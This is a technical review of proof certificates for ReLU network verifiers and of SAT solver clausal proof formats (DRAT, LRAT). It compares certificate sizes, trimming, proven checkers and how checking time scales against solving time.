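In *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, Gokavarapu (2025) writes every constraint as an inequality, including the bounds on variables, and gives each one a multiplier that is zero or positive. The multipliers prove a contradiction if adding the multiplied constraints cancels every variable and leaves a false statement such as 0 ≤ −1. Gokavarapu proves that a contradiction in d variables never needs more than d + 1 constraints, however many the verifier has collected.

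To see why, scale the multipliers so that they add up to 1. They then satisfy d + 1 equations, one for the cancellation of each variable and one for the sum. If more than d + 1 multipliers are nonzero, there are more unknowns than equations, so several multipliers can change together without breaking any equation. Either this change or its reverse does not raise the right-hand side of the combined inequality, so the contradiction survives. Because the sum is fixed, some multiplier must shrink. When one reaches zero, its constraint can be dropped, and repeating the process leaves at most d + 1 constraints.

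One of Gokavarapu's examples has two variables, the outputs z1 and z2 of two ReLU neurons:

- z1 ≤ 1/8
- z2 ≤ 1/8
- −z1 − z2 ≤ −1/3

With a multiplier of 1 each, the three inequalities add up to 0 ≤ −1/12. Any two have a common solution, so all three are necessary for this contradiction. They would still be enough if the verifier had derived a hundred more constraints on z1 and z2.

However, the two bounds of 1/8 are derived from x1 ≤ 1/2 and x2 ≤ 1/2, where x1 and x2 are the network's inputs, and from z1 ≤ x1/4 and z2 ≤ x2/4. A proof that starts from these inequalities has four variables and uses five constraints, which is again d + 1. The short proof is complete only if the certificate also proves the two bounds.

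For a whole network, d is large. Gokavarapu's encoding has one variable for each network input, two for each ReLU neuron (its input and its output) and one for each network output. For an ACAS Xu network, d is 5 + 600 + 5 = 610, so the theorem allows up to 611 nonzero multipliers. A Marabou vector for the same network has only about 605 entries in total, because Marabou's checker computes the multipliers for the bounds itself. A sparse format must also store the position of each entry. At eight bytes per number and four per position, 611 entries take 7.3 kilobytes, compared with 4.8 for the full Marabou vector.

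Contradictions found by the simplex algorithm already meet the limit. If there are m equations, a row of the simplex table combines at most m of them with bounds on at most d − m + 1 variables, for a total of at most d + 1. The theorem would be more useful for verifiers that add thousands of cutting planes, since it limits how many of them each contradiction needs. The certificate would still need a proof of each cutting plane used.

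The limit becomes much tighter if the checker first eliminates variables. Once every neuron at a leaf has a fixed phase, the network is a linear function of its inputs, and Gokavarapu gives the formula for it. For ACAS Xu this reduces d to 5, so six constraints are enough to rule out the leaf. The checker could rebuild the other multipliers by working backwards through the network, which takes about one multiplication per weight. But each undecided neuron adds a variable, so an ACAS Xu leaf with 100 of them could need 106 constraints, and image networks have hundreds of inputs. The approach therefore suits deep leaves in the trees of networks with few inputs. It has not yet been tested experimentally.

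A companion paper, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025), states that the time to check a vector is linear in the number of nonzero coefficients in the constraints and in the length of the numbers. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, so checking one dense vector takes about 13,000 multiplications, while checking a vector that uses only 20 neurons' equations takes about 1,000. The proof counts arithmetic operations, but multiplying two long fractions takes more than linear time with the usual methods, so the result is strictly true only if the numbers have a fixed length.

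Gokavarapu's checker requires every variable to cancel exactly, so a verifier cannot round the multipliers to 16 digits, and the exact fractions can be much longer. A slightly inaccurate vector usually still works in Marabou's format, because its checker tests only the sign of the result. A sparse exact vector could therefore have fewer entries than a Marabou vector but take up more space.

Neither paper reports an experiment. Gokavarapu recommends testing the method on the benchmarks of the annual verifier competition, but released no software with the paper.

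### Proving the property on a smaller network

Certificates should also shrink if the network has fewer neurons. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* proposes a two-part certificate. The first part is an ordinary Marabou certificate for a smaller, abstract network. The second proves that, for every input in the range, the outputs the abstract network allows include the original network's output. If the abstract network cannot violate the property, neither can the original.

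The abstract network comes from CORA, a verification toolbox that merges neurons with similar output ranges. CORA replaces each group of neurons with an interval, added to the next layer, that contains everything the group could contribute. In the paper's example, a network has five hidden neurons and one output. Over the input range, two of the neurons always output 0 and a third outputs between 0.09 and 0.11. Their weights to the output neuron are 1, 1 and −5, so together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45. The abstract network keeps the other two neurons and lets the output's bias take any value in that interval.

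A bias in Marabou is normally a single number. Marabou can represent an interval bias either as a pair of inequalities or as an extra input variable with its own bounds. The added constraints or variables offset a little of the saving.

To check the second part of the certificate, the checker repeats CORA's interval calculation layer by layer. This takes only a few multiplications per weight, so it should need much less computation than checking a tree of thousands of leaves. The checker also has to confirm that both parts concern the same abstract network. In the paper's own example, the inequalities for Marabou should use the bias interval from −0.55 to −0.45, but they use the interval from −0.05 to 0.45, which the paper gives elsewhere as the range of the network's output. A Marabou certificate for those inequalities could be valid but would prove something about the wrong network.

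The example is too simple to show whether abstraction makes proof trees smaller. All five neurons stay in one phase over the whole input range, so Marabou would need no case splits on either network. The only benefit here would be shorter vectors, with about 5 entries instead of about 11.

Merging saves case splits only if it removes undecided neurons, and these tend to have wide ranges. Suppose a neuron's input ranges from −3 to 5, so its output ranges from 0 to 5. If its outgoing weight is 2, removing it adds an interval of width 10 to the next layer. The abstract network may then have violations that the original does not. If the verifier finds one, CORA refines the abstraction, which makes the network more precise but larger, and the verifier runs again. A query that needs many refinements could end up with a network nearly as large as the original.

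The proposed algorithm runs these attempts with proof production turned off, so it can use any verifier at full speed. It waits for an UNSAT answer before running Marabou with proof production turned on. This avoids recording proofs for failed attempts, but the algorithm has to solve the last abstract network twice. If the proof run fails, the algorithm refines the network and continues. That could be the wrong response if the run failed because it ran out of memory, since the refined network is larger.

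The paper reports no certificate sizes or times. It presents smaller proofs as an expectation and leaves the implementation and evaluation for later.

### Dropping neurons from a robustness proof

Earlier work gives evidence that verifiers compute a lot of information that a proof may not need. In *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2024) investigated which parts of an image a robustness proof depends on. They studied the last hidden layer, where the verifier computes a range for each neuron's output, and called each range a proof feature.

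The ProFIt algorithm looks for a small set of features sufficient for the verifier to prove the property. It ranks each neuron by the largest effect it could have on the result, which is the size of its weight times the largest absolute value in its range. It then removes the lower half of the ranking and runs the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, those neurons stay removed; otherwise, the algorithm keeps the upper half and searches the lower half for more neurons to keep. Because each run halves the candidates, a layer of 1,000 neurons needs about ten runs.

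Banerjee and colleagues tested this on networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The table shows some results for the smaller of two sizes of image change. The last two columns give the average number of features kept, first with a random ranking and then with ProFIt's ranking.

| Data and training method | Proofs | Features at the start | Kept, random ranking | Kept, ProFIt |
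|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 459 | 100 | 20.3 | 2.0 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 415 | 1,000 | 93.3 | 6.0 |
| MNIST, certified | 482 | 100 | 9.5 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 277 | 100 | 30.4 | 11.1 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 298 | 100 | 31.2 | 9.7 |
| CIFAR-10, certified | 265 | 256 | 8.0 | 5.3 |

Adversarial training uses images altered to fool the network, and certified training uses bounds like those a verifier computes. Across all the networks and both sizes of change, ProFIt kept on average between 0.3 and 11 percent of the features. Even ranking the features at random removed most of them. This may be partly because the counts of kept features leave out neurons whose output is always zero.

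But the remaining features are not enough to prove the property for the original network. ProFIt removes a neuron by setting its outgoing weights to zero, so the verifier then proves the property for a changed network. Suppose the property holds if 0.1 + 3·f1 − 2·f2 is at least zero, with f1 between 1 and 2 and f2 between 0 and 1. The smallest possible value is 1.1, so the property holds. ProFIt could drop f2, because 0.1 + 3·f1 is also positive. A checker that received only the range of f1 could not rule out f2 = 10, which would violate the property.

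CORA's merging avoids this problem because it replaces the removed neurons with an interval that contains their contribution. Trimming lemmas from Marabou's certificates is also safe, since it leaves the network unchanged and keeps every lemma the contradictions depend on. ProFIt's percentages therefore cannot be used to estimate how much a certificate could shrink. They also cover only one layer. Banerjee and colleagues mostly used α-CROWN, which makes no case splits, so most of their proofs had no tree.

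### Bounds that the checker recomputes

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for neural networks in Lean, a programming language that is also a theorem prover. The framework's simplest certificates give a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. The checker recomputes each bound from the bounds of the previous layer and accepts the certificate's bound only if it is no tighter than the recomputed one.

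For example, suppose a neuron's input is 2·x1 − x2, where x1 and x2 are each between 0 and 1. The checker computes a range from −1 to 2, so it would accept a certificate that gave −1.5 to 2 but reject one that gave −1 to 1.8. It can also reject a true bound. If x1 and x2 are equal for every network input, the neuron's input is always between 0 and 1, but the checker would reject that range because interval arithmetic treats x1 and x2 as independent.

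Accepting looser bounds lets a verifier shorten the numbers in the file by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, as long as the final bound still proves the property. For an ACAS Xu network, two bounds for each of the 300 neurons take about 4.8 kilobytes at eight bytes per number, roughly the same as one Marabou vector. The file could omit these bounds, because the checker computes every interval itself.

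A certificate is more useful if it contains something that was hard to find. TorchLean also supports certificates for α-CROWN and β-CROWN, whose bounds on each neuron are linear functions of the network's inputs and can capture dependencies that intervals miss. For an undecided neuron with input b, the lower bound is ReLU(b) ≥ α·b, which is true for any α between 0 and 1. Some values of α give much tighter bounds than others, so α-CROWN searches for good ones. The checker only has to repeat the calculation with the values it is given.

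The format also includes the linear bounds, which take far more space than the α values. For a network with 784 inputs, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, and 512 ReLU neurons, storing two linear functions per neuron requires about 804,000 numbers, or 6.4 megabytes at eight bytes each. The α values, at most one per neuron, require no more than 4 kilobytes. Since the checker recomputes the linear bounds, a more compact format could leave them out.

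George and colleagues ran TorchLean on 30 queries from the standard MNIST_FC benchmark. The times appear to be totals for all 30.

| Where the bounds were computed | Method | Queries proved | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | Intervals | 0 | 6.05 |
| Lean | CROWN | 6 | 22.60 |
| Lean | CROWN with α | 6 | 14.21 |
| Outside Lean, CPU | α-CROWN | 13 | 8.39 |
| Outside Lean, GPU | α-CROWN | 13 | 7.67 |

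The external α-CROWN proved seven more queries than Lean did, but Lean had not checked its results. Certificates could close this gap if Lean accepted the α values for all 13 queries. The table does not show whether it would, because the results in the Lean rows come from Lean's own bound calculations. Those results are also not proofs in the strictest sense Lean allows. The program used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which runs outside Lean's logic, so rounding errors are still possible.

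A second experiment did check certificates produced outside Lean, but for a much simpler model, a linear classifier of 8-by-8-pixel digit images with 64 inputs, 10 outputs and no hidden neurons. Lean confirmed that 318 of 360 images kept their correct label under small changes, in an average of 0.032 milliseconds each. The classifier has no ReLUs to approximate or split, so its checking time is a poor guide to that of a deep network.

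Stricter arithmetic could make checking far slower. TorchLean includes a version of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic defined bit by bit in Lean, which George and colleagues used for one stage of training a neural controller. The stage took about 1,212 seconds, roughly 80,000 times as long as the 0.015 seconds it took in Python. This measured training rather than certificate checking, but a checker using the same arithmetic would probably also take much longer than the times in the table.

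None of these certificates covers a proof tree. The β-CROWN format can record that a neuron is active or inactive, but the checker accepts this only if the neuron's interval already implies it. To check a case split, the checker would first have to narrow the interval using that branch's assumption. George and colleagues say they are still working on implementing the full search with case splits in Lean. A certificate for such a search would need separate α values for each leaf, so its size would still grow with the tree. For an ACAS Xu tree with 13,000 leaves, 300 values per leaf would take about 31 megabytes, about half the size of Marabou's proof vectors for the same number of leaves.

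## SAT solver proofs of terabytes and how they are checked

A SAT solver decides whether any assignment of true or false to the variables of a propositional logic formula makes the formula true. If it finds such an assignment, the assignment is the certificate; if none exists, the solver can write a clausal proof of that. For some mathematical problems, these proofs have reached hundreds of terabytes or more. They contain no linear constraints or rounding, but their designers also had to decide how much reasoning to record and how much to leave to the checker.

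### A refutation in two steps

SAT solvers work on lists of clauses, all of which have to be true. A clause consists of literals (variables or their negations) joined by "or". Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives an example with two variables:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Each clause rules out one of the four possible combinations of values, so the answer is UNSAT. The proof adds two more clauses:

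- Step 5 adds the clause "x". To check it, suppose that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 false.
- Step 6 adds the empty clause, which can never be true. Clause 5 forces x to be true, clause 3 forces y to be true, and clause 4 is then false.

The checker tests each new clause by reverse unit propagation. It assumes that the clause is false, then repeatedly finds clauses with only one possible literal left and makes that literal true, until some clause has none left. A proof may also include instructions to delete clauses that are no longer needed, which saves the checker memory and time.

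Some proofs also use a weaker kind of step, which may remove solutions but never all of them. This allows a solver to exploit symmetry. For example, if the problem is to divide numbers into two interchangeable groups, the solver can put one number in the first group without loss of generality.

### Searching for clauses or looking them up

DRAT, the standard format for many years, lists only the clauses that the solver adds or deletes, so the checker has to find which earlier clauses justify each step. With millions of clauses, this is much the same work that the solver does during its own search. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, by Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), notes that DRAT proofs can be checked in time cubic in their size. Even so, the 2016 SAT Competition allowed 20,000 seconds for checking and 5,000 for solving, according to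 *Fast Verifying Proofs of Propositional Unsatisfiability via Window Shifting* (2016).

*Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016) introduced LRAT, which numbers the clauses and gives each step a hint. The hint lists the clauses that justify the step, in the order the checker should use them. In the example, step 5 has the hint "1, 2" and step 6 has "5, 3, 4". The checker looks up these clauses and never searches, so it is simple enough to prove correct. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues built two proven checkers, one in each of the theorem provers Coq and ACL2.

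Hints make the file longer. In *Efficient Certificate Checking*, Pollitt writes a proof for the same four clauses in both formats. The step that adds x is `1 0` in DRAT and `5 1 0 1 2 0` in LRAT, which adds the clause's number, the two hints and a zero to end the list of hints.

### Two hundred terabytes and two petabytes

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether the positive whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². Heule and colleagues found that this is possible for the numbers 1 to 7,824 but not for 1 to 7,825. Anyone can check the division up to 7,824 in a second, but the DRAT proof that none exists up to 7,825 is almost 200 terabytes.

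The computation used a method called cube-and-conquer. A cube is a list of assumptions, such as "variable 5 is true and variable 3 is false", and each cube defines a subproblem. One program divided the problem into a million cubes and then divided each of these again, which took 21,900 processor hours. A second program solved the subproblems in 13,200 processor hours. The whole computation took about two days on 800 cores.

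Checking took about 16,000 processor hours, less than half of the 35,000 taken by splitting and solving, but the checker does not have to repeat the search for good splits. Checking was slower than solving alone, averaging 60.6 seconds per subproblem against 47.5.

*Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) set the next record by proving that the fifth Schur number is 160. This is the largest n for which the numbers from 1 to n can be coloured with five colours without any a + b = c in a single colour. Finding the answer took 14 processor years, with 27,600 hours spent splitting the problem and 95,600 solving it. Converting the DRAT proof to LRAT took 20.5 processor years, and verifying it with a checker proven correct in ACL2 took another 15.6. Certifying the answer therefore took about 2.6 times as much computing as finding it.

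The reported size of two petabytes depends on the format. The proof takes 0.88 petabytes in compressed DRAT and 2.18 petabytes in compressed LRAT. Heule found that compression reduced DRAT files to about 45 percent of their size and LRAT files to about 30 percent, so the uncompressed proof would take roughly 2.0 petabytes in DRAT and 7.3 petabytes in LRAT. The uncompressed DRAT size is the one to compare with the 200 terabytes of the Pythagorean proof, and it is about ten times as large.

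Heule put the tools and parts of the Schur proof online but mentions no public copy of the whole proof. The Pythagorean proof took up 14 terabytes after compression, which Heule and colleagues considered too large to share, so they published 68 gigabytes of cubes instead.

### Keeping the subproblems instead of the proof

A list of cubes can replace a proof because the cubes record the part of the search that was hardest to find. Heule and colleagues illustrate this with a small tree of seven cubes:

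- 5, not 3
- 5, 3, 7
- 5, 3, not 7
- not 5, 2
- not 5, not 2, 3, not 6
- not 5, not 2, 3, 6
- not 5, not 2, not 3

Neighbouring cubes share most of their literals, so the file needs to store only one literal per cube. With ordinary compression as well, billions of cubes fit into 68 gigabytes, about one two-hundredth of the size of the compressed proof.

A reader who has the file can regenerate the DRAT proofs by running the solver again with the cubes as a guide. This takes about 13,000 processor hours, and checking the proofs takes the usual 16,000. The total of 29,000 hours is close to the 35,000 of the original computation, so the cubes save much more storage than computing. Heule and colleagues thought most people would find regenerating the proofs easier than downloading and decompressing many terabytes. Which is easier depends on the reader's equipment. A 14-terabyte download takes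 about 31 hours at one gigabit per second, while 13,000 processor hours would take a 16-core machine more than a month.

The reader does not have to trust the cubes. The new proof of a subproblem may differ from the old one, as long as it is valid. The reader also has to confirm that the cubes cover every case. A solver can prove this too, because negating each cube gives a clause, and the clauses together are UNSAT exactly when no case is missing. For the 10.3 million cubes of Schur number five, the coverage proof was only 3 gigabytes.

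APTP certificates for neural networks are similar in that they list the case splits and require the leaves to be solved again. But when a SAT solver solves a subproblem again, it writes a proof that a separate program can check, while APTPchecker relies on Gurobi's answer.

The published cubes are no longer easy to obtain. Szeider (2026) reports in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* that the project's web page was still online in August 2026, but its link to the 68-gigabyte archive was dead. Anyone without a copy has to search for good splits again to check the result.

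### Trimming backwards from the contradiction

Solvers learn many clauses that turn out to be useless. Suppose the solver in the four-clause example had also learned "y" from clauses 1 and 3. The final step uses clauses 3, 4 and 5, and clause 5 was derived from clauses 1 and 2. Neither step uses "y", so a trimming program can delete it.

Removing unneeded clauses from a proof is simple in LRAT because the hints record which clauses each step uses. The program starts at the empty clause, marks the clauses in its hint, then marks the clauses in their hints, until it reaches the original formula. It then drops everything unmarked. *Faster LRAT Checking than Solving with CaDiCaL* (Pollitt, Fleury and Biere, 2023) presents lrat-trim, a tool that does this without reading the literals in the clauses or opening the formula file. In DRAT, a program must first propagate, as a checker does, to find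 which clauses each step uses. Isac and colleagues use the same backward trace on the lemmas in Marabou's certificates.

Pollitt and colleagues found that trimming often made proofs two to three times smaller on problems from the 2022 SAT Competition. Some proofs of sudoku problems shrank to 1 percent of their original size, while others needed at least 80 percent of their clauses. Most of the proofs that needed so many clauses came from short runs of around 200 seconds, in which the solver fixed many variables early and then simplified the remaining clauses, adding a step to the proof each time.

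Checking a proof backwards requires holding the whole proof in memory, which usually takes far more space than the solver used. A checker that works forwards can delete each clause when the solver does, so it needs no more memory than the solver, but it also has to check the steps that the final result doesn't depend on.

### Writing the hints during the search

When a solver reaches a contradiction, it derives a new clause by combining the clauses that led there. LRAT requires those clauses as a hint, but a solver that writes DRAT discards them, and the converter later has to reconstruct them. Pollitt and colleagues modified CaDiCaL, one of the leading solvers, to record these clauses.

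Everything the solver does besides ordinary learning was the difficult part. CaDiCaL shortens the clauses it learns, and each literal it removes needs its own justification. It also replaces equivalent variables. For example, from "not A or B", "not B or C" and "not C or A", it can conclude that A, B and C always have the same value and replace B and C with A. The solver can list the rewritten clauses without hints in DRAT, but LRAT requires a hint for each one.

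An earlier format called FRAT allowed solvers to leave out the hints that were harder to produce, which a converter then filled in. The conversion was sometimes very slow. On one problem from Amazon Web Services, the converter took almost 10 hours to turn a 400-megabyte FRAT proof into a 3.8-gigabyte LRAT proof, although solving problems of this family took less than 10 minutes.

Pollitt and colleagues compared the three formats on the 127 problems from the 2022 competition that were known to be UNSAT. The figures include writing the proof, converting or trimming it, and checking it with cake_lpr, a proven checker:

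| Format the solver wrote | Extra time compared with solving alone |
|---|---|
| DRAT | 180% |
| FRAT | 125% |
| LRAT | 30% |

Their paper's title refers to the last row. With DRAT, certification took almost twice as long as solving, and with LRAT it took less than a third as long.

Producing LRAT instead of DRAT proofs slowed the solver CaDiCaL by 5 percent on average. Pollitt and colleagues added hints to every technique in CaDiCaL, whereas Marabou's developers had to switch some components off. The 5 percent excludes the time needed to write the longer LRAT files to disk, because both versions of the solver discarded their output during this test.

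### Checking while the solver runs

A solver that writes LRAT directly can send each step straight to a checker, so nobody has to store the proof. The checker keeps only the clauses that the solver has not yet deleted. Lammich's *Fast and Verified UNSAT Certificate Checking* tested this with lrat_isa, a checker he proved correct in the theorem prover Isabelle. On 151 problems from the 2022 competition, lrat_isa used about 6 percent as much processor time as the solver and 80 percent as much memory. Solving and checking together took 10 percent longer than solving without a proof.

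The results depend heavily on the choice of checker. With cake_lpr in the same role, checking took 61 percent as much processor time as solving, and the whole process took 43 percent longer than solving alone. The solver sometimes had to wait for the checker. Of the 151 problems, 13 failed, mostly because of memory limits or details of the input format.

Trimming is not possible in this arrangement, because the clauses needed for the contradiction are not known until the solver finds it. The checker therefore has to check every step. Lammich's results suggest that this adds little time if the checker is fast enough.

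Szeider applied the method to much larger proofs, using a checker written in Lean. The largest single proof, for a problem in graph theory, was 491 gigabytes. No more than 0.2 percent of its clauses were still in use at any point, but the checker needed 23 gigabytes of memory because it kept an empty slot for each deleted clause. Periodically removing these slots reduced memory use to 3.7 gigabytes but increased the processor time for checking by 45 percent.

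Szeider's largest experiment repeated the proof that any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. Heule and Scheucher (2024) first proved this in *Happy Ending*, using CaDiCaL and cake_lpr. Szeider solved the 312,418 subproblems again and sent 174 terabytes of LRAT to the Lean checker without storing any of it. The checker accepted every certificate, and Szeider estimates that checking took about 21 percent as much processor time as solving.

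This experiment also shows the main drawback of discarding the proof, which is that checking again requires solving again. Szeider wanted to combine the results into a single theorem in Lean, but the version of the tool used for the run recorded each check as an axiom about an input stream and gave all the streams the same name. The axioms therefore contradicted one another, and Szeider does not claim the theorem. A later version fixes the problem, but applying it would mean solving everything again.

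The table compares these computations with some of the smaller ones in Szeider's paper. The van der Waerden number w(2;3,k) is the smallest n for which every red-blue colouring of the numbers 1 to n contains three evenly spaced red numbers or k evenly spaced blue ones.

| Problem | Proof size | Solving (processor hours) | Checking (processor hours) | What was kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schur number five | 2.18 PB, compressed LRAT | 123,200 | 316,000, including conversion | Tools and parts of the proof |
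| Pythagorean triples | almost 200 TB, DRAT | 35,000 | 16,000 | 68 GB of cubes |
| Empty hexagon, 2026 run | 174 TB, LRAT | not given | about 21% of solving | No certificates |
| w(2;3,18) = 312 | 25.9 TB, LRAT | 4,045 | 1,087 | No leaf certificates |
| w(2;3,17) = 279 | 2.78 TB, LRAT | 224 | 111 | No leaf certificates |
| Queens on a 19 × 19 board | 566 GB, LRAT | 34 | 22 | 96 GB, compressed |
| Ramsey number R(4,4) = 18 | 85.5 GB, LRAT | 6.5 | 3.3 | The whole proof |

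All the later proofs here are smaller than the one for Schur number five. The hexagon proof looks similar in size to the Pythagorean one but probably contains much less reasoning, because it is in LRAT, which makes files longer. If LRAT lengthened the Pythagorean proof by the same ratio as the Schur number five proof, it would take up about 700 terabytes. The checking times for Szeider's smaller problems include building Lean theorems, which takes more than half of the total time on the Ramsey problem.

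### The speed of proven checkers

Checkers that had been proved correct used to be very slow. Lammich also timed several checkers on stored proofs, and the table gives their total processor time relative to lrat_isa on the problems they completed.

| Checker | Proven correct | Problems completed | Time relative to lrat_isa |
|---|---|---|---|
| lrat_isa | yes | 151 | 1 |
| lrat-trim, working forwards | no | 151 | 1.2 |
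| lrat-check | no | 150 | 3.6 |
| gratchk | yes | 147 | 9.2 |
| cake_lpr | yes | 138 | 16.7 |
| lrat-acl2 | yes | 57 | 105 |

Heule checked the proof for Schur number five with an ACL2 checker. If the ratio in the last row held for that proof, checking would fall from 15.6 processor years to about two months, but converting the proof from DRAT to LRAT would still take 20.5 years. A solver that wrote LRAT directly would avoid most of the conversion time.

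The newest measurements come from Philipp, who had AI agents write a checker in Rust and a proof of its correctness. Humans reviewed the specification but not the code. Philipp tested the checker on 65 proofs ranging from 10 megabytes to 4.6 gigabytes. On one thread, it was as fast as lrat-trim, the fastest checker in the comparison without a correctness proof. On eight threads, it took 38% of lrat-trim's time. The eight-thread figure excludes one proof because it contains a symmetry-breaking step, which lrat-trim does not accept.

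Hints allow the checker to use several threads. Each step lists the clauses it depends on, and those clauses are already written out in the file, so the checker can test step 1,000 before step 999. If every step passes, each clause follows from earlier ones and the whole proof is valid. However, eight threads that finish in 0.38 of the time one thread needs can use up to three times as much processor time.

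Philipp describes the timings as indicative, because they come from a single laptop that was running other work. Each ratio uses the median of three runs per proof, with the checkers taking turns, which should reduce the effect of that other work. The new checker was also about eight times faster than cake_lpr, but only on 29 proofs of up to 150 megabytes. cake_lpr offers a stronger guarantee, since its correctness proof extends to the machine code, while Philipp's relies on the Rust compiler. Philipp did not test lrat_isa, so it is unclear which of the two fast proven checkers is faster.

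Besides speed, a reason to prefer a proven checker is that unproven ones can accept false proofs. Philipp found three that do. lrat-check accepts an empty clause with no hints, which would "prove" that any formula is UNSAT. Version 0.2.0 of lrat-trim can wrongly accept a proof because of a clause that is always true, such as "x or not x". The standard DRAT checker, drat-trim, reads a number with a leading zero in base eight, so it reads −010 as −8. Solvers have no reason to write leading zeros, so this last error casts little doubt on earlier results.

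Even a perfect checker confirms only that the formula is UNSAT, and the formula may not express the intended question. Kaufmann and Saccomani (2026), in *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification*, describe how a tool's LRAT proof can pass for a faulty multiplier if the tool compares the wrong pair of circuits. They ruled out this error for 192 circuits by proving in Lean that the formulas match the circuit files. Lean checked each result in less than seven minutes.

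For the record-size mathematical proofs, a person could check the program that generated the formula by reading it. The program for the Pythagorean triples formula had 19 lines of C, and the one for Schur number five had about a dozen. A neural network query is harder to inspect because it includes every weight in the network.

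## Whether certificate cost grows faster than solving cost

A query can be harder because the verifier needs more case splits on the same network, or because the network is larger. Extra splits alone cannot make a Marabou certificate keep growing faster than the run that produced it, since every vector in the certificate corresponds to a step of that run. A larger network, however, makes each vector longer and slower to check. In the 2025 experiments, checking took about a quarter as long as solving on ACAS Xu, but about 1.3 times as long on CORA, whose network is much larger. Part of that difference may come from the checker program rather than the certificates.

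### The cost of each vector

Marabou adds a vector to its certificate only when it proves a leaf impossible or derives a lemma, so a certificate never has more vectors than the run had steps. On a given network, an easy query might produce a vector every hundred steps and a hard one a vector at every step. The number of vectors per step would then be a hundred times higher for the hard query, but it could rise no further. If certificate size or checking time grows faster than this relative to the run, the individual vectors have to be larger or take longer to check.

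The arithmetic needed to record a tightened bound depends on m, the number of equations. Marabou needs about k multiplications to tighten a bound using a row of the simplex table with k nonzero coefficients. To update the bound's Farkas vector, it combines up to k vectors of m entries each, which takes about k·m multiplications. An ACAS Xu network had about 300 equations in the 2022 encoding, so recording a tightening could take 300 times as much arithmetic as the tightening itself. The CORA network has 1,750 ReLU neurons and about 3,510 equations in the newer encoding.

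Isac and colleagues nevertheless measured an average overhead of only 5.7 percent. One likely reason is that bounds from the query and from case splits have zero vectors, which add nothing to the sum. Simplex itself also requires a lot of computation. One step can rewrite the whole table, which for ACAS Xu in 2022 had about 180,000 entries (300 rows by 600 columns). A typical equation in these networks has 51 terms, and updating a vector from a row of that length takes about 15,300 multiplications, less than a tenth of the number of entries in the table.

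Both of these costs are proportional to m, so recording does not become a larger share of Marabou's work just because the network is larger. Recording could be a much larger share of the work for α,β-CROWN, which passes linear bounds through the layers and has no simplex table to rewrite.

To check a vector, the checker multiplies it by the matrix of equations and multiplies each resulting coefficient by a bound. This takes at most about one multiplication per nonzero coefficient in the matrix, and most of these coefficients are the network's weights. An ACAS Xu network has 13,000 weights, and the CORA network has about 573,500.

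The number of nonzero coefficients equals m times the average row length, and updating one dense vector takes roughly that many arithmetic operations. Checking a vector should therefore take about as much arithmetic as one of the updates that produced it. By this estimate, an efficient checker would need no more time than a verifier that writes certificates, however large the network.

None of this holds for APTP certificates, which list only the case splits. A leaf with 100 undecided neurons has up to 2^100 combinations of phases. The verifier may have ruled them all out with a single bound calculation, while the checker has to solve a mixed-integer program that could take exponentially longer. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* reports that checking time relative to solving time varied widely. The problems the checker failed to finish tended to have more undecided neurons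 at their leaves. One remedy the draft proposes is to look for fixed neurons separately in each part of the tree, which would make the leaf problems smaller.

### Checking time compared with solving time

The table gives ratios calculated from the averages that Isac and colleagues published in 2025. It covers the four benchmarks for which the number of weights can be computed from the layer sizes.

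| Benchmark | Weights | UNSAT share of the queries averaged | Checking ÷ solving, untrimmed | Checking ÷ solving, greedy | Time to check one vector, untrimmed (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics | 448 | 9% | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.013 |
| SafeNLP | 4,096 | 20% | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 68% | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| CORA | about 573,500 | 100% | 1.28 | 0.17 | 33 |

The last column broadly supports the operation count. From Robotics to CORA, the number of weights rises about 1,280-fold and the time to check a vector about 2,700-fold. Checking a vector takes 17 to 58 nanoseconds per weight across the four benchmarks.

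The ratios of checking time to solving time are harder to interpret, because the solving times include SAT queries and the checking times do not. If SAT queries are faster to solve than UNSAT ones, the average solving time is too low for the UNSAT queries, which makes the ratio too high. This could explain why Robotics has a high ratio despite its tiny networks, since 91 percent of its queries are SAT. Only CORA's ratio avoids this problem, because every query in its averages is UNSAT.

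The ACAS Xu ratio is less exact but almost certainly lower than CORA's. The ratios would be equal only if UNSAT queries on ACAS Xu took about 52 seconds each and SAT queries about 716. However, SAT queries were faster than UNSAT queries when Isac and colleagues timed them separately.

Marabou's solving time per vector was about 0.9 milliseconds on ACAS Xu and about 26 milliseconds on CORA, a 30-fold increase. The time to check a vector rose about 150-fold, so the ratio of checking time to solving time rose fivefold. Greedy minimization lowered the ratio for both, but CORA's was still about six times as high as ACAS Xu's.

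The 150-fold increase is surprising because the CORA network has only 44 times as many weights. Its vectors may contain fewer zeros, which would make them slower to check. Its weights also take up 4.6 megabytes, while those of ACAS Xu take up about 100 kilobytes, small enough for a processor's fast cache. If the checker had been as fast per weight on CORA as on ACAS Xu, checking would have taken about 0.37 times as long as solving, instead of 1.28 times.

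Even on ACAS Xu, the checker is much slower than the arithmetic requires. A single processor core can do roughly a billion multiplications per second, so 573,500 of them should take about 0.6 milliseconds, but the checker took 33 milliseconds. A faster checker could probably bring CORA's ratio well below 1 with the same certificates.

Two benchmarks are also too few to establish how the ratio changes with network size. The CORA network has 784 inputs and ACAS Xu networks have five, and their queries check different kinds of properties. Either difference could affect how many splits and lemmas a proof needs.

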